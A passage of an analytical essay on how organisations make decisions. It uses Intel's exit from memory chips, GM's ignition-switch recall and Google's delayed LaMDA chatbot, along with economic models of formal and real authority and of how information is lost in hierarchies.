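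Meanwhile, Intel had found a second business almost by accident. A Japanese calculator maker ordered a set of chips in 1969, and Intel's engineers designed a general-purpose processor to fill the order. Intel put this microprocessor on general sale in 1971, and in 1981 IBM chose a later Intel microprocessor for its personal computer.

Top managers were much slower to change their view of the company. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) reports that they still thought DRAMs were critical at the end of 1984, although DRAMs had been a minor part of Intel's product mix for five years. They had long seen Intel as "the DRAM company", a phrase reported in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991).

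An outsider applying the single-agent model to this stated strategy in 1984 would have reasoned that Intel wanted to lead in memories, believed it could not do without them, and had a growing microprocessor business to fund the competition. The outsider would naturally have predicted that Intel would build a factory for the next generation of DRAMs and cut its prices to win customers back. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, Grove recalled a prominent financial analyst who scored each generation of memory chips like a round of boxing, with Intel winning one and Mostek or Texas Instruments the next. Anyone who thinks about the market that way assumes that Intel will compete in the next generation.

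Intel's managers had respectable reasons to stay in memory chips. They believed that DRAMs, which Intel made in large numbers, were the best product for perfecting new manufacturing methods for all its chips. They also believed that customers wanted to buy a full range from one supplier. If they were right, it made sense to lose some money on memory chips.

### A rule for dividing up the factories

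Chip makers print many chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and a factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month. At Intel, finance staff and production planners met regularly to divide the wafers among products. Their rule was to favour the products that earned the highest margin per wafer.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a wafer holds 200 working memory chips, which cost $2 each to make and sell for $3, for a margin of $200. The same wafer could hold 100 working microprocessors, which cost $10 each and sell for $30, for a margin of $2,000. The planners will give the wafer to microprocessors as long as customers want more of them. If Japanese competition then pushes the price of a memory chip down to $2, the memory wafer earns nothing. The planners will then give memories only the capacity that no other product can use, and they don't need an opinion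 about Intel's future to do so.

The rule also reinforced itself. Companies learn to make a chip cheaply by making a lot of it. Each wafer the planners took away from memories therefore slowed this learning, and Intel's costs compared worse with its rivals' the next time the planners met.

By the time Grove and Moore decided to leave the business, only one of Intel's eight factories was making DRAMs. DRAMs brought in about 5 per cent of the company's revenue, which totalled roughly $1.4 billion in 1985. But they still took about a third of research spending, which top managers controlled more directly. Grove told Burgelman that by the middle of 1984 some middle managers had also adopted a manufacturing process better suited to microprocessors than to memories, which left top management with fewer options.

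### The decision of 1985

In the middle of 1985, according to Grove's account, which FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* retells, he asked Moore, then chief executive, what a successor would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that a new chief executive would get Intel out of memories. Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. (Rumelt has Noyce in Moore's place.)

In Burgelman's account, Intel's planners had changed the company's course years before this conversation, and Grove and Moore ratified a move that was nearly complete. Business writers often present the conversation itself as the turning point. Grove wrote, in a passage reprinted by Westside Toastmasters, that senior managers needed "the sight of unrelenting red ink" before they could break with the past. Intel told its customers in a farewell letter, which TrendForce quotes, that worldwide capacity was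 driving prices to "unacceptable levels". The company lost $173 million in 1986, and findvalue23 reports that it cut 7,200 jobs, a third of its workforce.

Even after deciding to leave the memory business, Intel took about a year to do so. Grove admitted that a manager he had sent to wind it up talked him into continuing research on a memory chip they both knew Intel would not sell.

But Grove and Moore could do what the planners could not: move the DRAM researchers, who were among Intel's best process engineers, to microprocessors, and make the exit permanent. Under the margin rule alone, a jump in memory prices could have brought DRAMs back into the factories within months. When DRAMs became scarce and expensive in 1988, Intel did not resume making them.

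### Formal and real authority

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, by law, charter or position, while *real authority* is effective control over decisions. Moore and Grove had formal authority over Intel's factories throughout, but the planners had much of the real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models mathematically how different people can hold the two without anybody disobeying an order.

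In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. At least one would do serious harm, so neither person wants to pick at random. The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but both dislike the extra effort. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to the superior. In the simplest version, the subordinate has the same favourite with probability α, and otherwise the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to the superior.

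A superior who has learned the projects' values picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. A superior who has learned nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, because it may well be good and choosing blindly might be disastrous. So the subordinate's choice prevails whenever the subordinate is informed and the superior is not, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, there are three possible results:

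| Who is informed | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The superior, with or without the subordinate | 0.2 | The superior's favourite goes ahead |
| Only the subordinate | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | The subordinate's favourite goes ahead |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Nothing goes ahead |

The subordinate's choice prevails 64 per cent of the time, although the superior could overrule any choice. Both people are informed in 16 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.8), and if α is 0.8 they disagree in a fifth of those, so the superior overrules an informed subordinate in only about 3 per cent of all cases. An outsider who saw so few reversals might conclude that the superior was getting the projects they wanted.

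Subordinates put in less effort under heavier oversight, because investigating is a waste of time if the superior is going to decide anyway. Suppose the subordinate's favourite project is worth *b* to the subordinate. Being informed helps the subordinate only when the superior is uninformed, which has probability 1 − *E*, so the expected gain from being informed with probability *e* is *e*(1 − *E*)*b*. If the effort required reduces the subordinate's payoff by *be*²/2, the best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*. When the superior raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.5, *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance that at least one of them knows what the projects are worth falls from 84 to 75 per cent.

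A busy superior can therefore do better than one with time to spare. In the next example α is again 0.8, and the two superiors differ only in how hard it is for them to investigate. Each chooses the best level of *E* given the subordinate's effort.

| | Busy superior | Superior with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being informed with probability *E* | 0.9*E*²*B* | 0.6*E*²*B* |
| Superior's *E* | 0.2 | 0.5 |
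| Subordinate's *e* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Subordinate's choice prevails | 64% | 25% |
| Expected value to the superior | 0.712*B* | 0.700*B* |
| The same, less the cost of investigating | 0.676*B* | 0.550*B* |

A superior with more time would like to promise not to look into a decision, but the subordinate would not believe it, because the superior would still benefit from looking once the subordinate had done the work. Aghion and Tirole remark that a promise to play golf instead would not be credible either. Having too many subordinates makes the promise credible because it leaves the superior less time to look, and they argue that a well-designed firm will therefore always overload its managers somewhat.

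In this example the superior would do better still by giving up the right to overrule, because the subordinate would then always investigate and the superior would receive 0.8*B* without any effort. Superiors keep the right when a subordinate's preferred choice might do real damage, for instance to other parts of the company. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why head offices usually keep control of long-term investment and union bargaining, and leave manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to the divisions. Intel divided its decisions in much the same way. The weakness was that a long enough series of short-term manufacturing decisions amounted to leaving a business.

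Aghion and Tirole also expect subordinates to have more real authority when decisions are urgent and when the company can measure performance well. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, which ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses while head office concentrated on newer fields such as aircraft engines. Margin per wafer was a similar measure, and it gave Moore and Grove a reason to trust the planners' allocations without examining each one.

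The model fits Intel badly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will keep control of the activities they know best from experience. Moore and Grove had built Intel on memory chips, yet they lost control of memory production. In the model, people either know exactly what a project is worth or know that they have no idea. It leaves out people who, like Intel's top managers, are confident because of something they learned ten years earlier.

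Economists also disagree about whether a company can give formal authority away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that it always stays at the top, because the boss can overturn any subordinate's decision. On this view, delegation is a promise not to interfere, and it lasts only while the boss has reason to keep it. Moore could have ordered the planners in any month to reserve more wafers for DRAMs, so their power depended on his leaving the rule alone. Both accounts assume that staff will obey an order, which OpenAI's board could not count on in November 2023.

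### How researchers measure delegation

An organisation chart shows who has the right to decide, but it is a poor guide to who actually does. Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to find out, such as asking staff, checking whom decisions benefit and noticing whom colleagues try to win over. A researcher could also count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but the count would miss every proposal that a subordinate dropped because it was sure to be rejected.

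In 2012 Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, published the results of asking plant managers directly. In the summer of 2006 their team interviewed managers by telephone at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries, with a response rate of 45 per cent. The firms had between 100 and 5,000 workers. The interviewers asked four things:

- How much could the plant manager invest without approval from headquarters?
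- Who decided whether to hire a permanent full-time worker for the shop floor?
- Who decided whether to introduce a new product?
- Who made decisions about sales and marketing?

The answer to the investment question was a sum of money. Interviewers scored the other three answers from 1 (headquarters took every decision) to 5 (the plant manager had complete power). They asked follow-up questions to learn how decisions were made in practice, not just under the formal rules. A manager who needed a signature from headquarters scored 4 if headquarters had never refused one, and 3 if it agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Bloom and colleagues then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

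To test the measure, the team interviewed a second manager, at a different plant, in 72 of the firms. The two managers' scores had a correlation of 0.51, which is high enough to show that some companies generally delegate more than others, but a single interview gives only a rough measure of this tendency.

Firms in Sweden, Britain and the United States delegated most, while those in Greece and Asia delegated least. Delegation was also greater in larger firms, in plants with more graduates and in plants owned by foreign multinationals. In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2009) also linked delegation to stronger competition in the firm's market.

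Bloom and colleagues focused mainly on trust, which they measured as the share of people around a firm's headquarters who agreed that most people can be trusted. Where that share was 12 percentage points higher, firms scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on delegation, or half that after the researchers allowed for country, industry, size and skills. The link was clear when the chief executive and plant manager worked at different sites, but much weaker, and possibly due to chance, when they shared one. That makes sense if trust substitutes for being able to watch somebody. Multinationals also seem to take their habits abroad, so a Swedish-owned plant in California would typically have more autonomy than a French-owned one.

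The link between size and delegation follows from the limits on a chief executive's time. Suppose solving all of one plant's problems would take the chief executive half a year. If plant managers solve 90 per cent of their problems themselves, each plant takes up a twentieth of the chief executive's year, and the firm can have 20 plants. If they solve 95 per cent, it can have 40. Trust matters in the theory behind the survey because a chief executive who expects plant managers to take bribes from suppliers will want to leave fewer decisions to them.

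About 81 per cent of the variation in delegation was unrelated to a firm's country or industry, which may be the most useful result for a forecaster. Two manufacturers in the same business and the same country can differ greatly in who decides, so an outsider has to find out about each one separately. The survey is also a limited guide to companies unlike those in its sample. These include Intel, which had over 20,000 employees in 1985, and AI developers, which have no plant managers because many of their teams work on the same model.

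### Did Intel simply want profit?

A defender of the single-agent model can reply that the outsider of 1984 assumed the wrong goal for Intel. Intel's top managers chose the margin rule, or at least kept it, because it made money. A forecaster who ignored the talk about memory chips and assumed that Intel wanted profit would have predicted that it would shift its factories to microprocessors and eventually stop making DRAMs. Krasner's argument about presidents applies here, since top managers had set the rules by which everyone else decided.

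This reply is largely right about where Intel ended up, but it explains less well what the company did on the way there. If Intel wanted only profit and believed that DRAMs were a lost cause, it should not have spent a third of its research budget on them. The defender can answer that Intel believed DRAMs improved its manufacturing of everything else. That would justify the research, but the factories should then have been making DRAMs in large numbers, because the high volume was why DRAMs were thought to teach the company so much. To predict both the research budget and the factory schedules, a forecaster has to assume that top managers held one belief and that the planners' rule reflected another, which means no longer treating Intel as a single agent.

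It is also easier to pick the right goal in hindsight. In 1984 Intel's leaders would have described it as a memory company, and an outsider could reasonably have believed them. The market share figures were a better guide, because a company that had let its share fall for ten years was unlikely to start defending it.

Allocating capacity by margin per wafer can also reduce long-run profit. Planners who follow such a rule strictly will give little capacity to a new chip that earns nothing this year, even if it would be very profitable in five years. A forecaster who assumes that the company wants long-run profit will expect it to invest in the new chip, while one who knows the rule will expect the chip to wait for capacity until somebody senior enough makes an exception.

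## General Motors' ignition switch: how problems fail to reach the top

Intel's top managers could see their memory business shrinking, even if they were slow to act. Senior managers at General Motors (GM) did not hear about a fault that was killing the company's customers. GM began selling cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2002 and recalled the first of them in February 2014. Mary Barra, its chief executive, testified that she learned of the faulty switch a week before the recall.

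If the key slipped out of position while the car was moving, the engine cut out, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags stopped working. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. Wider counts include 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries in IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015), and at least 169 deaths in Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue*.

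Two investigations supply most of the evidence. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, whose firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses for his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). Prosecutors ran a criminal inquiry and attached a statement of facts to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM admitted that the statement was true.

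In October 2005, a GM employee was driving a new Chevrolet Impala at 45 miles per hour when a pothole knocked the ignition out of position and the car stalled in traffic. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), she emailed that this was a serious safety problem and added, "I am thinking big recall". Her prediction fits the single-agent model, in which a company that knows its cars can stall in traffic ought to fix them, if only to avoid lawsuits. GM did not recall that Impala until June 2014. The cars with the longest record of deaths were two smaller models with the same kind of fault, the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt.

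### A matter of convenience

A spring-loaded plunger holds an ignition switch in the "Run" position. GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the switch, roughly the twist from a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the pivot. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the new switch turned with less. Correcting it would have caused delay and added cost. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on.

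Customers and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalls. In November 2004 engineers opened the first of six inquiries into changing the switch on new cars, and proposals went to several committees. One of these, as Valukas describes it, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car to catch faults in one system that affected another. But according to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to the Senate, the engineers investigating the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail too. They closed the first inquiry in March 2005 because no solution offered "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a better key, which would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car.

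The engineers had classified stalling as a matter of customer convenience. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Valukas's finding that GM staff consistently understood that cost should not be a factor once they had identified a safety problem. Because stalling was classified as a convenience problem, a fix had to justify its expense. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued unsuccessfully that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should pay for a remedy whatever the cost.

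The label had some support outside GM. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, agreed that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. A car that runs out of petrol also stalls. But the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) points out that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case on the question in 1976.

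In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that they could switch it off with a knee. GM publicly advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings and told a newspaper that the problem was not a safety issue. It also sent dealers a bulletin offering a plastic insert for the key. The manager of the product investigations group, which looked into faults in cars already on the road, kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so a dealer who searched for that word would not have found the bulletin. About 430 customers received the insert over the next nine years.

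In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a longer plunger, which made the switch much harder to turn. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number. New cars were safer, but the old ones stayed on the road, and anyone who later compared the two saw the same part number listed for both.

### The lawyers and the salvage yard

People outside GM were the first to connect the switch to the airbags. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer reported that, in a crash that killed two teenagers, the switch seemed to have been in the "Accessory" position and to have disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion two months later and cited GM's own bulletin. That year GM asked an engineer to track Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not inflated, but nobody told him what to produce or by when, according to the Valukas report as quoted by Aerossurance.

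GM's lawyers also learned of the crashes, but one lawsuit at a time. By early 2011 some of them knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition, and outside lawyers had warned that a jury might award punitive damages. GM settled a lawsuit over a nursing student's death in Tennessee. The settlement solved the lawyers' problem by closing the claim, but it didn't fix the other cars.

ACC Docket, a journal for company lawyers, defended GM's lawyers against the charge that they had missed an obvious trend. It listed invented yearly claim counts of 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12 for the ignition, alongside claims about other components that were also drifting upwards. Few lawyers would pick out the ignition from such a table without already knowing about the defect. This is a fair warning about hindsight, but it applies mainly to the early years. In July 2011 lawyers at GM were worried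 enough to call an unusual meeting with the product investigations group, which then assigned an investigator.

The investigator had made little progress by March 2012, when several engineers went to a salvage yard to look for electrical faults. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They bought fish scales from a bait shop to measure the force, and then found the 2005 bulletin. Proper tests in May confirmed that most of the older switches were below specification. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, some staff, including GM's safety director and the lawyer who advised on recalls, knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

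GM was legally required to report a known safety defect within five working days. Instead, the group spent more than a year looking for the best remedy and trying to explain why later cars were unaffected. DeGiorgio told them he had made no relevant change. In April 2013 a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed him X-rays of an old and a new switch whose plungers differed in length. He still denied knowing of any change, but took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million in August.

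On 17 December 2013, the recall proposal reached three vice presidents who had the power to approve it. They asked for more study. Aerossurance quotes Valukas as explaining that nobody had told them about the deaths, so they felt no urgency.

Barra had run GM's global product development since 2011. She testified that she heard in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on 31 January 2014 that it involved the ignition switch. A senior executive who worked on a solution in 2012 reported directly to her for part of the time he was working on it, but she said he never mentioned the problem. GM's general counsel, Michael P. Millikin, testified that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February (*Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*).

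| Event | Time until the recall of 7 February 2014 |
|---|---|
| DeGiorgio approves the switch, early 2002 | About 12 years |
| First death described by prosecutors, July 2004 | 9 years 7 months |
| DeGiorgio corrects the switch in new cars, April 2006 | 7 years 10 months |
| GM assigns an investigator, summer 2011 | 2 years 6 months |
| Certain staff know the switch can disable airbags, spring 2012 | About 20 months |
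| Barra hears of the switch, 31 January 2014 | 7 days |

GM first recalled about 700,000 cars, and by the end of March it had recalled more than 2 million. It paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty, forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal charges and set aside $575 million for civil lawsuits. By October 2017 its penalties and settlements had reached about $2.5 billion, according to Aerossurance.

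### Why the warnings stopped

GM had a formal process for escalating such problems, longer than the simple rule in Pennarun's essay. The product investigations group studied faults and presented them at a weekly meeting of two managers and a lawyer. If those three thought a fault might be a safety defect, it went to a review committee and then to the three vice presidents. The people at each stage decided what was serious enough to pass on. In the summer of 2005, those at the weekly meeting decided not to pass on the switch problem, and they did not have to tell anyone above them.

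A large company needs such filters. GM typically ran hundreds of investigations and about 30 recalls a year, and its chief executive had less than a minute a year for each of about 200,000 employees. Most of the cases that lower levels reject should be rejected, but a manager who never sees them can't notice when one was rejected by mistake.

Raising an alarm could also damage an employee's career. Steven Oakley, who worked on the Cobalt, told Valukas's investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Budget rules also discouraged people from proposing fixes. According to the Valukas report, anyone who proposed a change that affected other models became responsible for the cost in those models as well. A manager who needed a one-dollar part for one model might therefore have to pay for it in six. Some employees took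 no notes at safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers didn't want any, which made it harder for the next investigator to learn what had been said.

Finally, many people dealt with the problem without anyone taking responsibility for it. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees". He could not identify an actual decision maker. Barra described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson discusses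 what he calls the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a failure when many people contributed to it.

### The arithmetic of loss

Two economists described how hierarchies distort information. Gordon Tullock, a former American diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that subordinates who want promotion tell their superiors what those superiors would like to hear. Anthony Downs added in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials have to condense the information they receive from below, and tend to keep whatever makes them look good. He imagined a hierarchy with seven levels in which each official passes on half of what they receive. After six steps, the person at the top gets one sixty-fourth of the original information.

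Much of a warning is lost even under more favourable assumptions. If each manager has seven subordinates, a company of 1,000 people has four steps from bottom to top. If each step passes on 80 per cent of a warning's content, 41 per cent (0.8⁴) reaches the top. GM would have had seven steps, and 21 per cent would have reached the top.

People passing on a warning leave out whatever seems irrelevant or awkward, so what is lost matters more than how much. The sums above ignore this, because they assume that all parts of a warning are lost evenly. In December 2013 the vice presidents had a proposal to recall the Cobalt in front of them, but it lacked the one fact that would have made them hurry.

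Downs suggested several remedies, including bypassing levels, adjusting for a subordinate's known bias, and getting the same information from more than one source. The last relies on the same principle as the Navy's independent Polaris teams. Suppose a warning must pass through four steps, and at each one it has an 80 per cent chance of being passed on whole and is otherwise lost. It has a 41 per cent chance of arriving by one route, a 65 per cent chance of arriving by at least one of two independent routes, and a 79 per cent chance with three.

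Engineers, lawyers, customers and journalists all raised the problem at GM, but many of these routes led to the same manager in product investigations. Having several routes therefore helped less, because a new warning could go to the person who had rejected an earlier one. The manager took part in the 2005 test drive, approved the press statement and kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin. He was in charge when his group failed to follow up the airbag reports in 2007, and he attended the lawyers' meetings in 2011 and 2012. In April 2012 he wrote to colleagues that he had not heard of complaints about the Cobalt's switch since 2005, although an engineer's boss had recently told him about the findings at the salvage yard.

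### Jackall's managers

The sociologist Robert Jackall studied how managers learn to avoid bad news. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), he spent several years in the early 1980s interviewing 143 managers, mainly at a textile company, a chemical company and a public relations firm, whose names he changed. Dozens of other companies had refused to let him study them.

Jackall found that managers left the details to their subordinates but took the credit themselves. A boss who did not know the details could not be blamed for them, and subordinates learned not to burden the boss with what Jackall called guilty knowledge. Managers also changed jobs often enough to leave their mistakes to their successors. At the chemical company, managers put off replacing a worn-out set of coke ovens, and the ovens' eventual collapse cost far more than replacing them would have. Each manager in such a company has good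 reason to keep quiet, even though everyone would be better off if somebody spoke.

Jackall's managers would have recognised the GM nod. His study offers a plausible explanation of why people who are neither stupid nor cruel can keep silent, but it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. He chose companies partly by who would admit him, and nobody can check his accounts of the firms whose names he concealed. People also tell interviewers more about the scandals they remember than about warnings that were passed up and dealt with.

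### Did GM trade lives for money?

Many people accept a simpler explanation, which treats GM as a single greedy agent that knew the switch was deadly and decided that a recall would cost too much. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, call the affair an "elaborate cover-up", and the US Secretary of Transportation said that GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015).

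GM's history makes the charge believable. In 1973 a low-level GM engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated that deaths from fires after crashes cost the company $2.40 a car, based on 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each. A company lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that it was among the most damaging documents GM could ever have to produce.

But even Ivey's method would have favoured fixing the switch. A better key would have cost less than a dollar a car, or under about $2 million for the 2 million cars. The 15 deaths that GM acknowledges, at $200,000 each, come to $3 million. Preventing ten of them would have covered the cost of the keys, even without allowing for inflation since 1973 or for lawsuits. The Georgia settlement alone cost more than the keys would have. Even if a greedy company had hoped that nobody would find out, it would have been risking large losses to save less than about $2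 million.

The engineers of 2005 don't appear to have made any such calculation, because they did not expect deaths. The prosecutors, who had no reason to protect GM, agree with Valukas on this. Barra told staff that Valukas had found no evidence of a trade-off between safety and cost, as DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* also reported. That is true only in a narrow sense, because engineers did weigh cost against stalling after deciding that stalling was not a safety issue.

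The charge of concealment is much stronger for the period after the spring of 2012. By then certain employees knew that the defect could kill, and they kept it out of the normal recall process. In October 2012 GM staff assured NHTSA that the company handled safety problems promptly, while dealers kept selling used Cobalts with a certificate that covered the ignition. The group wanted an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation before telling anyone. Money was one of their motives, but they were also keeping the problem from GM's own vice presidents, so it is hard to call the concealment a decision by GM. Prosecutors announced no charges against individual employees when they settled with the company.

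Valukas may have been too gentle. GM was paying him, and Insurance Journal (2014) described his law firm as GM's outside counsel. The Center for Auto Safety called his report a whitewash. It complained that he had not established who chose the short plunger in 2001, when a longer one already existed, and had ignored 2,004 claims of death or injury that GM itself had reported to NHTSA. Those claims cover the recalled models in general, so the total does not show how many involved the switch. NHTSA, which had the claims, also failed to identify the defect, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*. NHTSA does not sell cars, so greed cannot be the only reason an organisation overlooks such a pattern.

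### Adding up what employees know

American courts sometimes deliberately treat a company as one mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. Banks must report cash withdrawals of that size, but the bank had not reported these. It argued that no single employee had known both the facts and the law. The trial judge told the jury that if employees each knew part of the reporting requirement and together knew all of it, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court upheld the conviction on 31 counts, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape a duty by doing so.

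Under this doctrine of *collective knowledge*, GM knew by the end of 2004 that the switch could disable the airbags. Certain employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the ignition off. DeGiorgio knew by early 2002 that the switch was too weak, and by the end of 2004 other engineers knew that it was shutting off cars on the road. The prosecutors could point to people who had made the connection themselves by the spring of 2012, so they did not need to combine what different employees knew.

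Courts have good reasons to want this fiction. The duty to report a defect belonged to GM, not to any employee, and as the U.S. Department of Justice notes, no employee could report one to NHTSA until the three vice presidents had decided it existed. If only an individual's knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by making sure that no individual knew enough. Treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's gives it a reason to put that knowledge together before a prosecutor does.

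The fiction works less well for dishonesty. Someone who lies has to know that the statement is false, and combining what three honest employees each know, a third of the truth apiece, does not show that anyone lied. In 2010 a federal appeal court refused, for a similar reason, to let collective knowledge prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims to the government. In the bank's case, the jury had to find separately that the bank had broken the law wilfully.

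Predicting what GM would do in 2005 required knowing what the few people at the weekly meeting believed, and they thought a stall was an inconvenience. A forecaster who applied the courts' rule, and assumed GM knew everything its staff knew, would have wrongly predicted a recall that year.

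## Google's unreleased chatbot: how departments protect their interests

Unlike General Motors' senior managers, who heard about the faulty switch very late, Google's leaders knew all about their company's chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In May 2021 Sundar Pichai showed the audience at Google's annual conference two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions, as Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months later, most people still could not use LaMDA.

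Google did not release the first popular chatbot, though a forecaster who treated it as one agent in 2021 would probably have expected it to. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, in 2017, and it had the data centres and the customers. By November 2026 Google had caught up, although many people had predicted after ChatGPT appeared that bureaucracy and dependence on advertising would keep it behind.

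### From Meena to LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, his team wanted to release it in 2020, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with an early language model. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

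Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked Google to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not make the chatbot public. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay at Google, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a start-up that released its chatbots to the public the following year. Since Pichai stepped in himself, middle managers cannot have been refusing the requests without his knowledge.

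Google did give LaMDA a limited release in 2022, when it let a small number of people try the chatbot through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but changed its mind when his claims caused controversy inside Google. Google introduced AI Test Kitchen at that conference, so if Lemoine is right, it presumably dropped a plan for a wider release.

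### Who had something to lose

Four groups inside Google had reason to be wary of a public chatbot.

| Group | What it could lose | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Search and advertising | Clicks on adverts | Changes to the search page |
| Lawyers | Lawsuits over copyright, privacy and competition | A launch, if the senior review council agreed |
| Communications staff | Google's reputation | Nothing formally, but leaders listened to them |
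| Responsible-AI reviewers | The standards they had to uphold | On paper, any project they reviewed |

Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue in 2021. The reporters Grant and Metz explained in December 2022 that a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertiser's link. The lawyers' worries appear in a slide presentation from the same winter, which listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. The New York Times reviewed the slides for an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that examined plans for new AI products.

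The reviewers had less power than their formal role implied. According to Google's undated summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, they decide whether to pursue a project, or a council of senior executives decides if several products might be affected. But Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that two employees said most products did not have to go through an ethics review. The exceptions included research papers, cloud products and sensitive areas such as biometrics. If so, reviewers could block most products only when teams chose to submit them.

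It is harder to say which of these interests kept LaMDA inside the company, because most of the evidence is people's memories. The best record from the time is of a staff meeting in December 2022, where an employee asked whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Dean was answering critics in front of his staff, so he had some reason to make the delay sound deliberate.

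Later recollections mostly agree with him:

- Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that leaders always had public relations in mind. They also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into praising Hitler in 2016. Nemade worked on Google's chatbot only until 2020, so he saw the refusal of Meena but not the later ones.
- Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave the bluntest account. Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), and it had also spent too little on computing power.
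- Pichai said in April 2026 that the version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher standard for its products, as PPC Land reports.

The evidence that Google feared for its reputation is therefore good, because it comes from people who were in a position to know. The evidence that Google was also protecting its advertising is weaker. It comes from unnamed current and former employees, who told reporters quoted by Fox Business that executives worried about both, and from outsiders who worked out what the company stood to lose. Their accounts describe a worry among executives and do not mention a veto by the advertising business. But Google was under investigation for monopolising search, so it was unlikely to admit to such a motive.

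### Blocking rights and the status quo

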